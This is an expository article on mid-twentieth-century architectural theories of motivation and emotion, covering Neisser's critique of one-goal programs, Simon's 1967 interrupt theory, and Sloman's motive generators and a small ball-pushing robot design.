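# Architectural theories of motives and emotions in early robot cognition research

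## Programs with one goal and people with many

Architectural theories of motives and emotions explain states such as wanting, fearing and grieving by describing the parts a mind would need for them. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists worked on these theories from the 1960s to the 1990s, thinking about both people and future robots. They used *architecture* to mean the parts of a mind or program, what each part does, and how the parts connect. They asked which architecture would suit a creature that has many aims, can attend to only a few things at once, and lives in a world that keeps changing while it thinks.

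The research grew out of a criticism of early artificial intelligence (AI). By the early 1960s, programs could prove theorems and play chess, and some of their programmers offered them as explanations of human thought. Critics replied that each program worked on a single task, whereas people always have other things on their minds.

### How a one-goal program works

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, were the leading figures in this early research. Their *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) requires a theory of problem solving to predict how well someone will do on a given task, explain which processes the person uses and which mechanisms carry them out, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. A program could serve as such a theory because it specifies every process it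 uses, and a psychologist can compare its steps with a person's.

At the end of the same year, Newell and Simon's (1958) *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* described the General Problem Solver, which became the group's best-known program. The user gives it a starting situation, a desired situation and a set of operations that turn one situation into another. The program finds a difference between the current situation and the desired one, and picks an operation that would reduce it. Often the operation cannot be applied yet, so making it applicable becomes a subgoal, which may need subgoals of its own. After dealing with a subgoal, the program returns to the goal above it.

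A toy example from Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, shows the same kind of control in miniature. Someone has to walk to the 1400 block of an American street, the stretch where the house numbers start at 1400. Two short programs will do it:

- *Reach the 1400 block.* Walk one block and cross the intersection. If this is the 1400 block, stop; otherwise repeat.
- *Walk one block.* Step with the left foot, then with the right. If the block has ended, stop; otherwise repeat.

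The interpreter, the part of the system that carries out instructions, begins with the first program. The instruction to walk one block is too complicated to execute directly, so the interpreter goes down a level to the second program and executes the instruction to move the left foot. It has to keep track of its place in both programs, or it would reach the corner and have no record of which instruction came next.

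The left foot moves because the walker is covering a block, and the walker is covering a block because the top program calls for reaching the 1400 block. Every step in such a system is justified in this way, as a means to that one goal. A programmer could add a line about looking out for traffic, but in this scheme the only reason for it would be that being run over would keep the walker from reaching the 1400 block. Nothing in the program corresponds to the walker's caring about staying alive as well as about getting there. The program also has no provision for the walker to get hungry, notice an old friend, or wonder halfway along whether the trip is worth making.

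A program needs only one goal to prove theorems, but having only one is a defect when the program is offered as a theory of people, who have many. Critics objected to the claim that it was such a theory.

### Neisser's objections

The objection that Simon took most seriously came from Ulric Neisser, an American psychologist. Neisser was no enemy of the new psychology. In its tribute to him, the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology* credits his 1967 book *Cognitive Psychology* with bringing together research on perception and related topics. Four years before that book, in an article in *Science* with the title "The imitation of man by machine", he argued that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought. In the passage that Simon quotes, Neisser names three features of human thinking that he found missing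 from every program then in existence or in prospect:

1. It grows. A person's thinking takes place within a long process of development and adds to that process.
2. It starts out in close association with emotions and feelings, and never wholly loses the connection.
3. It serves many motives at once, as does almost everything else that people do.

The walking program fails on all three counts: it will make its thousandth trip exactly as it made its first, it has no feelings about the trip, and it has only one reason for making it. Simon's example of a speaker giving a talk makes it hard to defend the program on the grounds that walking is trivial and that people also do simple things single-mindedly. The speaker attends to the content but also watches the listeners' faces and posture and adjusts to them in many small ways. The speaker wants to inform the audience and may also want to please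 it, impress it, or earn its love. These further motives shape the sentences as the speaker produces them, so a theory that treated the talk as the pursuit of one goal would misdescribe it.

Neisser thought his three points were connected, and it is easy to see how the second and third might be. Someone climbing a cliff has much more reason to be afraid if they want to stay alive as well as reach the top.

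Simon agreed with Neisser that development played a small part in the programs of the day, that emotions played almost none, and that most programs seemed to run under a single top-level goal. He thought the contrast with human behaviour would be glaring even if it were only a difference of degree. But Neisser took the missing features to show that the whole comparison between programs and people rested on a mistake, while Simon thought nobody had yet added the parts that would supply them. In his 1967 paper, he answered Neisser by proposing mechanisms that end some goals and interrupt others. He left growth and development for another occasion, and the researchers who followed him on motives and emotions also worked mostly on the other two objections, the lack of emotions and the single goal.

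*`Noncognitive' States and Processes*, part of the foreword to an introductory AI book published some two decades after Simon's paper, still listed this complaint among the standard objections to the field. According to the objection, AI might have something useful to offer about perception, inference and planning, but not about motivation and emotion. The foreword calls the point that programs have a single top-level goal "correct and important". People have many wishes, fears, principles and ambitions, and any of these can affect how they plan, or even how they see an object or understand a sentence. The foreword also supports Simon's view that a designer can begin to deal with this complexity without giving up on computation.

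### Goals, motives and the trouble with "emotion"

A *goal* is a state of affairs that a person or program is working to bring about. A *motive* is a specification of something to be done, achieved, kept or prevented, which tends to influence action. Motives are broader than goals because they include wanting to keep something as it is and wanting something not to happen, which the word "goal" fits awkwardly. They also include wants that have not led to action, since a motive only tends to influence it. A woman who has wanted for years to learn the cello, but has never touched one, has a motive that other motives have so far outweighed. The walking program cannot have a motive of that kind, because everything in the program gets done when its turn comes.

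In *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz complain that writers use the word "emotion" with different meanings, and that some confuse emotion with the more general category of *affect*, which also includes moods, attitudes, desires, preferences, intentions and dislikes. Everyday examples show how different these are. Terror at a lunging dog is clearly an emotion. Irritability that lasts from waking until noon is a mood, and need not be about anything in particular. A man's love for his sister is an attitude, which can last fifty years and is still there when he is asleep or absorbed in work. Liking tea more than coffee is a preference, and hardly anyone would call it emotional.

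Someone trying to build a mind needs to distinguish simple preferences from states like terror, because they seem to require different machinery. A simple preference might be just a stored ranking that puts tea above coffee. Terror seizes a person's attention and interrupts whatever they were doing, so a design that is to explain it needs some account of how attention gets captured. If "emotion" covers both, the claim that robots will have emotions could mean that they will have simple preferences, which nobody would dispute, or that they will be capable of panic, which is much more surprising.

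Even in its narrower sense, "emotion" may cover several kinds of thing. In a footnote, Simon called emotion "a mixed bag of phenomena" that may involve diverse mechanisms, and he conceded that his own theory probably did not account for the intense feeling some people have when listening to music. Researchers also have different aims. As Sloman and colleagues point out, some want to understand natural phenomena, while others want to make useful artefacts, such as characters for entertainment or sympathetic computer interfaces. An animated character that droops convincingly when the player loses meets the second aim, but researchers can learn very little about grief from it.

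There is no agreed definition of emotion, but the central cases include states such as fear, anger, grief and excited anticipation. These interested the architectural theorists because, in each case, something that bears on what a person cares about disturbs, or could disturb, whatever else is going on in that person's mind.

### Sloman and Croucher at Sussex

Aaron Sloman came to these problems from philosophy. In a note to the online edition of his 1978 book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, he explains that it was mainly about the importance of what he later called virtual machinery for biology, psychology and philosophy (Sloman, 1978). A virtual machine exists as a running program. A word processor, for example, is a machine for editing text, but no separate piece of hardware corresponds to it. The idea appeals to philosophers of mind because, if a mind is something of this kind,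 they can study its architecture without first knowing everything about the brain.

Sloman also brought a philosopher's method. He opened *Towards a grammar of emotions* (1982) with the question he most liked to put to students in philosophy of mind, which was whether a goldfish could long for its mother. To do so, the fish would need some way of representing her. It would have to believe that she is not nearby, be able to represent the possibility of being close to her, and desire that possibility. These requirements are demanding for a goldfish, and they come entirely from thinking about what "longing" means.

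Philosophers call this *conceptual analysis*. *Conceptual Analysis*, another part of the same AI foreword, describes it as exploring the structure of familiar concepts: what they apply to, how they relate to each other, and what part they play in thought and communication. The foreword adds that this is difficult because people are largely unaware of how their own concepts work, and it lists many words that AI had so far neglected, including "want", "enjoy", "afraid" and "embarrassed". Without such analysis, a programmer could build something and label it "fear" with no way to tell whether the label was correct.

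But analysis only yields a specification. The central step in the *design-based approach* is to find what could satisfy that specification, explaining a mental state by working out what design would produce it. A designer starts with the demands a creature faces, asks what parts would meet them, and then looks at what states those parts can get into when they run together. A design that produces something like longing shows that its parts are sufficient for it, but not that they are necessary or that human beings are built the same way, which would take evidence about human beings.

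*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) is the best-known statement of the approach. Sloman wrote it with Monica Croucher, who was also at the University of Sussex. It appeared as a Sussex report in August 1981 and, in the same year, as a six-page paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Vancouver. In the abstract, they support the title's conclusion by arguing that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions, so understanding emotions requires first understanding motives and the processes they set going. That in turn, they argue, requires studying the architecture of the whole mind.

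Sloman never claimed to have invented the central idea. In *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group, he traced it to Simon "and no doubt others before him" (Sloman, 1990). A year later, *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) named Simon's 1967 paper, Sloman's 1978 book and the 1981 paper as sources for the fundamental features of motivation. Sloman and Croucher therefore inherited both Neisser's complaint and Simon's first attempt to answer it. This left them with the question of what one must add to a program with one goal to get a mind with many motives.

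*`Noncognitive' States and Processes* breaks that question into smaller ones: what produces new motives, how a mind should represent its motives, what selects one motive for action over another, and how a fear or a preference should affect the pursuit of some other aim. All four are trivial for a system with one goal, such as the walking program. The programmer wrote its only motive, so nothing produces new ones, and a line at the top of the program is enough to represent it. With a single motive, there is nothing to select and no other aim for a fear or a preference to affect. The questions become hard as soon as a system has a second goal that the first does not explain.

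The following sections take up those questions one mechanism at a time and describe the programs that researchers built to test the mechanisms. They cover Simon's theory, where a robot's motives could come from, how a motive might gain attention, the 1981 argument, and the dispute over whether emotion is part of the design or a by-product of it. They end by comparing this work with a much later claim about advanced AI, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). The thesis seems nearly to follow if motives are parts that a designer can choose, but how nearly depends on how much the designer can change them without changing the rest of the mind.

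## Simon's 1967 theory of ending and interrupting goals

Simon answered Neisser by changing the existing programs as little as he could. He kept their top-down control and asked what such a system would require to look after many needs in an unpredictable world. Simon claimed little originality for the psychology, which followed D. O. Hebb, D. B. Lindsley and others. His contribution was to fit their ideas about motivation and emotion into theories that described thinking as a program. He had presented an early version in a lecture at Harvard in March 1963, the year of Neisser's article.

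### One thing at a time

Simon's theory assumes that the human central nervous system is basically a *serial* processor, meaning that it does only a few things at a time, and that a tightly organised hierarchy of goals controls what it does. The walking program has both features.

Simon's assumption that only a few things happen at a time needs a unit of time and a unit of content. The unit of time matters because any serial machine gets through many jobs in an hour, and an observer who checks once an hour cannot tell whether it did them together or in turn. Simon set this unit at about a tenth of a second because the simplest reflexes take about that long. His unit of content was the *chunk*, a single familiar symbol such as a digit or a short word. In these units, he assumed that the processes at work in any tenth of a second affect only about seven chunks out of everything in memory. Anything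 more interesting takes a long run of such steps. Memorising a pair of nonsense syllables, for example, takes about 30 seconds, or some 300 steps, and not much else can happen in the meantime.

Simon supported the assumption partly with evidence about attention. Everyday experience and laboratory experiments suggest that people can attend to only a few chunks of information at once. He accepted that much happens outside consciousness, but he thought that certain processes need attention and so must compete for it.

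Simon also argued that a highly parallel system would have trouble behaving coherently. If two components run at the same time and exchange results through a shared memory, each needs some indication of how recent those results are, and the more often the two interact, the more exact their timing has to be. Something must synchronise them, and Simon held that this coordinator would itself work serially. He thought that people can pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs only because a supervising program synchronises the two movements. The argument makes a good case for a serial coordinator wherever activities depend closely on each other, but a weaker one for the claim that the activities themselves must take turns. Simon knew of at least one highly parallel model, his colleague Walter Reitman's ARGUS, but considered it too undeveloped to judge.

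### How a goal ends

A processor that works on one thing at a time needs ways to stop, or the first goal to arrive would keep it for good. Simon listed four conditions under which a subroutine can end and hand control back to the program that called it:

- *Achievement.* The subroutine has reached its subgoal, such as a proof of a theorem or a move that leads to checkmate.
- *Satisficing.* The result is good enough. A search for a profitable course of action might stop at the first one that yields at least a set number of dollars, and a search for a chess move at the first one that wins at least a pawn.
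- *Impatience.* A set amount of time has run out, and the program perhaps takes the best option found so far.
- *Discouragement.* The program has tried a certain set of methods and all of them have failed.

A designer can combine these stopping rules. Someone looking for a flat might take the first one with two bedrooms at a tolerable rent, settle for the best one seen so far if none has turned up by Friday, and give up if no agent in town has anything to offer. Impatience and discouragement, which sound like emotions, require only a clock and a list of options to cross off in this scheme. Chess programs of the time already had rules of this kind. Simon also used them to explain how a creature with several needs can drop one goal and move on to the next. If it could stop only on success, an impossible goal would keep it from ever meeting its other needs, such as food.

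### Many goals without interrupts

Simon described two ways for a serial system to serve several goals. The simpler is *queuing*, which means handling them one after another. Biological goals come from drives. Noba's *Drive States* defines a drive state as an affective experience, such as hunger or thirst, that motivates an organism to pursue goals generally beneficial to its survival and reproduction. In Simon's scheme, a drive evokes a goal, such as finding food. If the organism is idle, it starts a suitable program at once. If it is busy, the new goal can wait until the current program ends.

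Queuing works under two conditions. First, the needs must take up only a small fraction of the organism's time on average. In an invented example, a person who spends a quarter of an hour getting water every six hours and an hour getting food every ten hours uses about 14 per cent of their time on the two needs. Second, each goal must arise well before survival depends on achieving it. Hunger, for instance, must start while the body still has enough stored food to last through the likely search for more. Where needs recur at regular intervals, as the need for sleep does, a fixed timetable can supplement or replace the queue.

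The other way to serve several goals is to put several criteria into one goal. Simon's example is a gentleman who wants to satisfy his hunger, but also wants to do so in a dinner jacket, with a knife and fork, and with cooked roast beef that he obtained legally. A program that tests possible behaviour against all these criteria need not single out one as "the goal". One could call dining in his dinner jacket the gentleman's goal just as well as satisfying his hunger. Simon added in a footnote that hunger may still be the more fundamental goal in some sense, since he was considering only the tests that determine when the program should stop.

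Chess programs, too, chose moves by several criteria: the safety and development of their pieces, control of the centre, and the opponent's freedom to move. Simon concluded that serial programs could already respond to many motives at once. If they seemed single-minded compared with people, he thought this was mainly because programmers had given them criteria that were too simple, not because they lacked a basic mechanism.

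This is a good reply to the charge that a serial program can pursue only one goal, but it helps less when the criteria conflict. Suppose Simon's speaker wants both to inform and to please the audience, and the truth is unwelcome. Checking the available sentences against the list of criteria shows that none meets them all, but the speaker still has to decide which criterion to relax, and the paper gives no general account of how to decide.

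Nothing so far involves emotion. Simon used "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time, so a system with a queue and some well-chosen criteria has motivation in that sense.

### Deadlines and interrupts

A queue fails when goals have deadlines. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a much later book chapter that restates Simon's theory, gives the example of someone planning dinner on the walk home when a car comes at them fast. In a pure queue, the goal of getting out of the way would wait until the walker had finished planning dinner. A lighter workload would not help, because the delay depends on how much of the current program remains. Even if the needs take up only 14 per cent of the walker's time on average, a minute's delay is too long. Simon thought a leisurely queue would be enough in a mild environment, but that the real world is not always mild.

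He therefore added an interrupt system, which has two requirements. Some processing must run continuously, or almost continuously, to notice conditions that call for a change of activity. The noticing program must also be able to interrupt the current program when it detects an urgent need. The organism may then abandon the old program or return to it later. It can resume the program only if the system has recorded where it stopped, as the interpreter in the walking example does.

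Simon conceded that noticing would run "substantially in parallel" with the main activity, which seems to conflict with the assumption that the brain does one thing at a time. But he pointed out that a serial processor can get much the same effect by switching rapidly between the two. At ten steps a second, a processor that used every tenth step for noticing would check its surroundings once a second. That is often enough for a pan of milk on the stove, though perhaps not for a stone in flight, so a processor in a more dangerous world would have to use more of its steps for noticing.

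Some programs already had simple interrupts. For example, EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum's theory of rote learning, modelled people memorising nonsense syllables shown on a rotating drum. When the drum turned, EPAM could break off its learning and attend to the new syllable.

Simon thought that human interrupts serve needs from three sources. Some needs arise from uncertain events in the environment, such as a loud noise that signals danger, and people are more likely to notice these events when they are both intense and unexpected. Others are physiological, and an internal stimulus usually signals that the body is about to run out of something. The rest come from associations in memory, as when a person in a meeting suddenly remembers leaving the iron on.

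### Hunger and thirst with numbers

In Simon's treatment of hunger and thirst, each drive has a level that rises with the hours of deprivation, generally faster for the need with the smaller store. When the level reaches the drive's threshold, the goal becomes urgent and interrupts whatever is going on.

Simon gave no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Thirst rises by 10 units an hour and has a threshold of 60, while hunger rises by 4 units an hour and has a threshold of 40. A person who has just eaten and drunk starts a very long task. For simplicity, meals and drinks take no time, each returns its drive to zero, and the person does not sleep.

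| Hour | Thirst (threshold 60) | Hunger (threshold 40) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Work begins |
| 6 | 60 | 24 | Thirst interrupts; the person drinks |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | Hunger interrupts; the person eats |
| 12 | 60 | 8 | Thirst interrupts again |

At hour 10 both drives are at 40, but only hunger interrupts, because the system compares each drive with its own threshold, not with the other drive.

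The right threshold depends on the environment as well as the body. If thirst rises by 10 units an hour and starts to do harm at 100, a threshold of 60 leaves four hours to find water. In a desert where the search usually takes six hours, the threshold could be no higher than 40. An organism whose threshold is too high might start searching too late, even if it has an excellent program for finding water.

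If the person in the example continues the same routine, both drives reach their thresholds at hour 30 and become urgent together. Simon specified when a need may interrupt, but he gave no rule for choosing between needs that interrupt at the same time and said little about the problem. Later theorists took it up, and they also developed his threshold into a filter that protects attention as a whole.

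### From interruption to emotion

Simon brought emotion into the theory by considering how sudden, intense stimuli affect people. These stimuli disrupt the brain's electrical rhythms and often arouse the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate, and so prepare the body for effort. People exposed to them also commonly report the feelings that go with emotional behaviour.

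Simon interpreted the change in the brain as an interruption of the interpreter, in which a new hierarchy of goals replaces the current one. In his account, bodily arousal is a later effect. As evidence, he cited Lindsley's review of animal studies, which reported that animals still displayed emotion normally after experimenters destroyed much of the connection between the central and autonomic nervous systems. That would be hard to explain if arousal had to come first. Simon then assumed that emotional feelings come from internal stimuli that the arousal produces.

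Following Hebb, Simon insisted that emotion interrupts behaviour more often than it disrupts it. The program that takes over is usually a sensible response, inherited or learned, and may be elaborate. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft, for example, does much more than flinch. But if the stimulus is persistent as well as intense, it goes on to interrupt the response itself. Someone who starts for the door when an alarm sounds may never get out if each new burst of noise stops them. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* makes a similar point, that excessive interrupts can worsen a situation by making it harder to deal with. On Simon's account, then, panic needs no separate mechanism, because the one that rescues people from danger can also produce panic by firing too often.

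### Learning and other people

Experience can change which stimuli interrupt and what response follows. Simon illustrated both changes with an unskilled cyclist trying to hold a conversation. At first the cyclist keeps breaking off to attend to the road. Early responses also tend to overcorrect, so the cyclist jerks the handlebars after a wobble and causes a worse wobble, which interrupts again. With practice, the corrections become smaller. The cyclist also acquires a single program with a richer goal, to carry on the conversation while keeping balance. Balance is then one of the criteria for choosing what to do next, so the need to restore it seldom interrupts the conversation. As interruptions become less frequent, the cyclist also shows fewer signs of emotion.

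The theory predicts that emotion will be strongest when needs are urgent, unexpected and unfamiliar. It also allows for learning that goes wrong. If an interruption fails to prevent pain, the organism may respond more hastily and less suitably next time. Simon noted that standard laboratory methods produce neurosis by placing excessive real-time demands on the organism.

Simon used the same reasoning to explain why dealings with other people involve so much emotion. Interrupts are most useful where the surroundings change quickly and unpredictably. Flying sticks and stones or a loss of footing are examples of such changes, but other people are the most active and consequential part of a person's environment. Anyone working with others has to keep track of their reactions while doing the job.

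In Simon's theory, growing up has two opposing effects on social emotion. A child gradually learns to treat more things in other people's behaviour, such as a pause or a change of tone, as reasons to interrupt current activity, which should make social life more emotional. The child also learns to predict and handle these reactions, which should make it less emotional. An experienced salesman, for example, finds customers less stressful because he can predict how they will respond to him. Simon admitted that his theory could not determine which effect would be larger. Common observation suggested to him that social emotion typically grows through adolescence and then gradually declines in adult life. The theory is compatible with this pattern, but it would be equally compatible with the reverse.

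### Is emotion the interrupt?

In his conclusion, Simon described the second of his two central mechanisms as "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion". Earlier in the paper he was more careful, claiming only a close connection between interrupts and much of what people usually call emotional behaviour. The stronger claim has counterexamples, since interruptions can occur without emotion and emotions without interruption.

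Some interrupts are not emotions. EPAM interrupts its learning when the drum turns to a new syllable, but no one considers this an emotional reaction. Pain interrupts more forcefully than almost anything else, but *Emotions and desires as interrupts* does not class it as an emotion. Keith Oatley and P. N. Johnson-Laird, who built their own theory on Simon's, held that hunger, one of Simon's main examples, is not in itself emotional either. If they are right, an interrupt must have some further feature to count as fear or anger.

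Some emotions also occur without an interrupt. Simon concedes one case in a footnote on music, where an absorbed listener's arousal does not come from an interruption. Happiness looks like another in Oatley and Johnson-Laird's *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (1987), where it typically occurs when subgoals are being achieved and leads the person to continue with the plan. Oatley and Johnson-Laird also objected that emotions and moods can last long after the event that set them off. In their example, someone watching television alone in the house hears a door open. The fright interrupts at once, but the person stays vigilant for a while. An interrupt can explain the switch from one activity to another, but to explain the vigilance they added signals that hold the whole system in a particular mode until it has satisfied or abandoned the new priority.

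Simon also said little about how emotions feel. He listed feeling among the effects of an interrupting stimulus, along with bodily arousal and the change of goals, but concentrated on the change of goals. His theory therefore explains much more about a frightened person's behavior than about the experience of fear.

The paper reports no new experiment, and Simon did not build a program that demonstrated the whole system. He relied on earlier physiology, everyday observation, and a few programs that already had rudimentary versions of his mechanisms. He came closest to a test in discussing *latent learning*, which is learning about things irrelevant to the animal's current goal. Psychologists had argued in the 1930s and 1940s over whether it happens. Simon held that motivation affects learning only by directing attention, so a hungry rat looking for food in a maze can also learn where it will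 get an electric shock, because the shock interrupts the search. He predicted that a hungrier rat would be less sensitive to such interruptions and would learn less from them. If an experiment confirmed this, it would support the link between drives, interrupts and attention, but it would not show whether the interrupt is an emotion.

In a footnote to *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon later described his 1967 paper as a sketch. He wrote that emotion and motivation seemed to require more detail about physiological structure than the cognitive phenomena he was discussing.

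In the 1967 paper, Simon also explained little about where goals come from. Drives evoke the goals of finding food and water, and alarming stimuli trigger emergency programs. But Simon thought that people use queues and timetables to manage the whole range of adult goals, most of which are neither bodily needs nor emergencies. The gentleman in his example already wants to dine in a dinner jacket, and the theory has no mechanism that could have produced that wish.

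## Motive generators and where a robot's goals come from

Sloman took up the question Simon had left open and made the source of goals part of the design. People keep acquiring new wants throughout their lives, so something in them must produce those wants. A designer can ask what triggers this mechanism, what it produces, and whether experience can change it. Sloman began developing this idea in his 1978 book and was still defending it in 2009 against researchers who assumed that every motive must rest on an expected reward.

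### A store of motives

Chapter 6 of the book sketches the architecture of a whole mind. Sloman gives it a store of beliefs, a store of resources such as tools and skills, a catalogue of what each resource can do, and a motivational store. The motivational store holds goals, preferences, principles, fears, tastes, ambitions and descriptions of situations to avoid. Decision-making processes must have access to the whole motivational store, whereas some simple programs of the time could access only the most recently added goal.

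Most of these motives are idle at any moment. A motive may be too new to have led to any planning, it may depend on a condition that has not been met, or a moral principle may override it.

Sloman preferred the store to hold motives explicitly, in a notation that other parts of the system can read. A system can also have aims that are only implicit in its procedures. A chess program might reliably protect its queen without containing any statement that the queen is worth protecting. It would be much harder for such a system to identify the reasons for its actions or revise how it makes decisions.

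The design also needs what Sloman called a process-purpose index, a record of which activities serve which motives. Suppose a man is driving into town to buy paint and return a library book when his wife rings to say that she has bought the paint. He should skip the paint shop but keep driving, because he still has to return the book. A program with one goal hardly needs such a record, but without it a system with many motives would keep cancelling activities it still had reason to do, or finishing ones that no longer served a purpose.

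Several processes add new purposes to the store. If the system wants to go to Liverpool but has no ready procedure for getting there, it can adopt the purpose of planning the trip, and it may well have a procedure for that. If it finds several suitable procedures, choosing between them becomes a new purpose. If it fails at something and cannot tell whether bad luck or a bad method was to blame, it also stores that question, which may lead to experiments later. Sloman thought that infants could hardly learn as much as they do in their first years without a strong drive to answer questions and solve problems, and he found it paradoxical that people call this activity "play".

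Sloman did not build this system, and he admitted that a team of experienced programmers could not build it from his description. The description works better as a list of requirements, one of which is that new purposes must be able to appear while the system is running.

### Generators, comparators and where they come from

A *motive generator* is a mechanism that creates new motives whenever certain conditions hold. It can produce a motive that serves no earlier one. In contrast, a system forms the new purpose of planning a trip to Liverpool because it already wanted to go there.

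Suppose a woman hears that her neighbor has broken his leg, and she wants to take him some soup. Her kindness is a motive generator. Whenever she learns that somebody near her is in difficulty, it produces a desire to help that person. The generator contains nothing about soup or broken legs, and it remains after the neighbor has recovered and her desire to bring him soup has gone.

The teacher has also promised to phone her daughter at six, just when the soup will be ready. Her rule of putting promises before favours is a *motive comparator*, a mechanism or rule that ranks motives or chooses between them. It does not produce motives, so it would have no effect here if she had made no promise.

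Other mechanisms can produce generators. As a child, the teacher tended to take on the concerns of adults she admired, including her grandmother, who looked after many of the neighbours. This tendency was a *generator of generators*, because it gave her a lasting source of wants rather than a single want. If her grandmother had collected clocks, the same tendency might have left her wanting every old clock she saw.

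The soup needs leeks, so the teacher also wants to go to the shop. This motive is *derivative*, meaning she has it only as a means to something else. If she finds leeks in the cupboard, she will stop wanting to go. Her wish that her neighbour should not suffer is *non-derivative*, because she holds it for its own sake. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that a derivative motive can matter much less than the motive it serves. The neighbour's comfort may be very important to her, but the trip to the shop matters little if his sister could just as easily bring him a meal.

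These distinctions developed over about a decade. The revised online edition of Sloman's book separates first-order motivators, such as goals and desires, from second-order generators and comparators, such as attitudes, policies and preferences. In 1981, Sloman and Croucher sketched different types of motives and included generators in their theory of emotion. They held that triggering a motive generator can disturb processes that other motives have started, just as fulfilling or violating a motive can. In the teacher's case, news of the accident might make it hard for her to keep reading, even before she has decided what to do about it.

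According to Sloman (1990), his 1987 paper "Motives, mechanisms, and emotions" elaborated the 1981 argument a little. Beaudoin and Sloman quote its definition of *motivators* as mechanisms and representations that tend to produce, modify or select between actions "in the light of beliefs". This covers the teacher's want, her kindness and her rule about promises. The reference to beliefs excludes simple reflexes. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick whatever the person believes, whereas the teacher's kindness leads her to make soup only because she believes soup would help.

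By this definition, Simon's thirst mechanism, with its rising level and threshold, was a simple motive generator. But Sloman objected in his book that a single number cannot adequately represent a state such as hunger. People in some communities happily eat caterpillars or locusts, which equally hungry people elsewhere find revolting. A generator for human hunger would therefore have to produce a structured motive, such as wanting the kind of thing that one's community counts as food. Simon's thresholds could still determine when hunger should interrupt, while something else determined the content of the motive.

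By 1996, motive generators had become a prominent part of Sloman's architecture. *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996), a talk for a workshop on cognitive modelling, described them as running concurrently and asynchronously, so that each can produce a motive at any time without waiting for the others or for the planner. This is useful because the conditions for different wants arise independently. For example, the neighbour may break a leg while the teacher is still thinking about her daughter. Because a new motive can also arise at a very inconvenient moment, the architecture needs some way to protect attention.

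In chapter 10 of the 1978 book, Sloman goes further and allows a robot to change its own motive generators. He accepted that a program must start with some desires and some ways of deciding, because without them it would have no basis for deliberating or acting. But over a long history of dealing with the world and with other agents, it could change its goals, its rules for generating and comparing them, and even the mechanisms that make such changes. Its designers might not recognise the result. Sloman thought that the program's actions would then depend on its own motives and not on its designers', and he could not see what more freedom could require.

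He suggested that such a program might try out different goals and principles to find which are "most satisfactory to live with". The program would need some way to measure satisfaction. It might judge a new principle by the comparators it already has, as a person might give up a strict rule about punctuality after finding that it spoils friendships. Or it might have a general signal of how well things are going, and then something close to reward would guide how its motives develop. The 1978 proposal does not specify which method to use, and a robot with motive generators could use either.

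### Why there need be no top goal

Every step in the walking program ultimately serves the goal of reaching the 1400 block. The teacher's actions serve several ultimate goals. She goes to the shop for leeks to make a soup that will help the man next door feel better. She looks for her glasses so that she can read a novel, which she enjoys. She saves money for her daughter's sake. Her neighbour's comfort, the pleasure of the novel and her daughter's welfare are all ultimate goals, and none is a means to the others.

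This is why Beaudoin and Sloman say that no single top-level goal can explain human behaviour. If an agent has two non-derivative motives, and neither serves any other motive, its motives form at least two separate chains. The agent may still coordinate them very well. One trip to the shops can serve two purposes, and a comparator can select which to deal with first, but coordination does not make either purpose a means to the other.

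Human motives need not derive from a hidden top goal of survival, though many of them do help people to survive, presumably in part because of evolution. A thirsty person usually just wants a drink, without first reasoning that water would prevent dehydration. Whether a motive is derivative depends on how it arises in the agent, so a motive can benefit the agent without having been adopted for that benefit. Sloman adds that behaviour may serve purposes that are not the agent's own, since much of what animals do serves a community or a gene pool. He suggests that genes may need their carriers to act at times in ways that are irrational from the carrier's own point of view. A bird that exhausts itself feeding its chicks would be an example if its top goal were really its own survival.

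Another candidate is the goal of satisfying as many of one's motives as possible. Some people may have this goal, but it cannot be the source of all their other motives, because it depends on them for its content. If the teacher no longer cared about her neighbour, her daughter or her novel, the goal of satisfying her motives would give her nothing to do.

Simon combined all of his gentleman's criteria into one goal, which is a convenient way to write a stopping test. But the criteria are still independent, and including the jacket among them doesn't explain why the gentleman cares about it.

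### A robot that wants a ball to roll

Sloman's 2009 note *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* makes the same case with a design small enough to check by hand. It is meant to show that a machine can have a motive without expecting any benefit from it. The design has four steps:

1. Perception adds what the machine perceives to a store of beliefs.
2. A mechanism copies some of the beliefs into a store of desires.
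3. Another mechanism selects one of the desires.
4. A planner works out how to bring about what the desire specifies, and the machine acts on the plan.

The second step turns a record of what has happened into a goal. The copied item can have the same symbols in both stores, and only its use changes. In the belief store, the machine uses "the ball is rolling" to keep track of the world, so it deletes the item when the ball stops. In the desire store, it keeps the item when the ball stops, because the goal is then unmet.

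In an invented example, a small robot is in a room with a ball, a box and a sleeping dog. Its copying mechanism picks out events in which something starts to move, and its selector takes the newest desire. The dog's tail brushes the ball, and the robot's perceptual system records that the ball is rolling. The copying mechanism adds this to the desire store, which already contains "the lid of the box is opening" from earlier in the day. After the ball comes to rest under the table, the selector picks the newer desire, that the ball is rolling. The planner finds that pushing a ball makes it roll, but that the robot can push only what is within reach and the ball is too far away, so the robot adopts the derivative motive of getting to the table. It goes there and pushes the ball, and its perceptual system records that the ball is rolling. The desire now matches a belief, so the robot removes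 it.

The robot never calculates a reward. The type of event triggers the copying, recency determines the selection, and the planner looks for an action with the right result. None of these steps uses an estimate of how good it would be for the ball to roll or how the robot would feel about it. The motive exists because the copying mechanism produced it, which is what Sloman meant by *architecture-based motivation*.

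The final match does not act as a reward in this design, though a critic might call it one. The robot did not adopt the desire because it expected a match, and a match does not make it more likely to adopt similar desires in future. The match is only a stopping condition, like the test for the 1400 block in the walking program. Reward would have a role if a designer made the robot favour desires it has fulfilled before, but the robot has motives without that mechanism.

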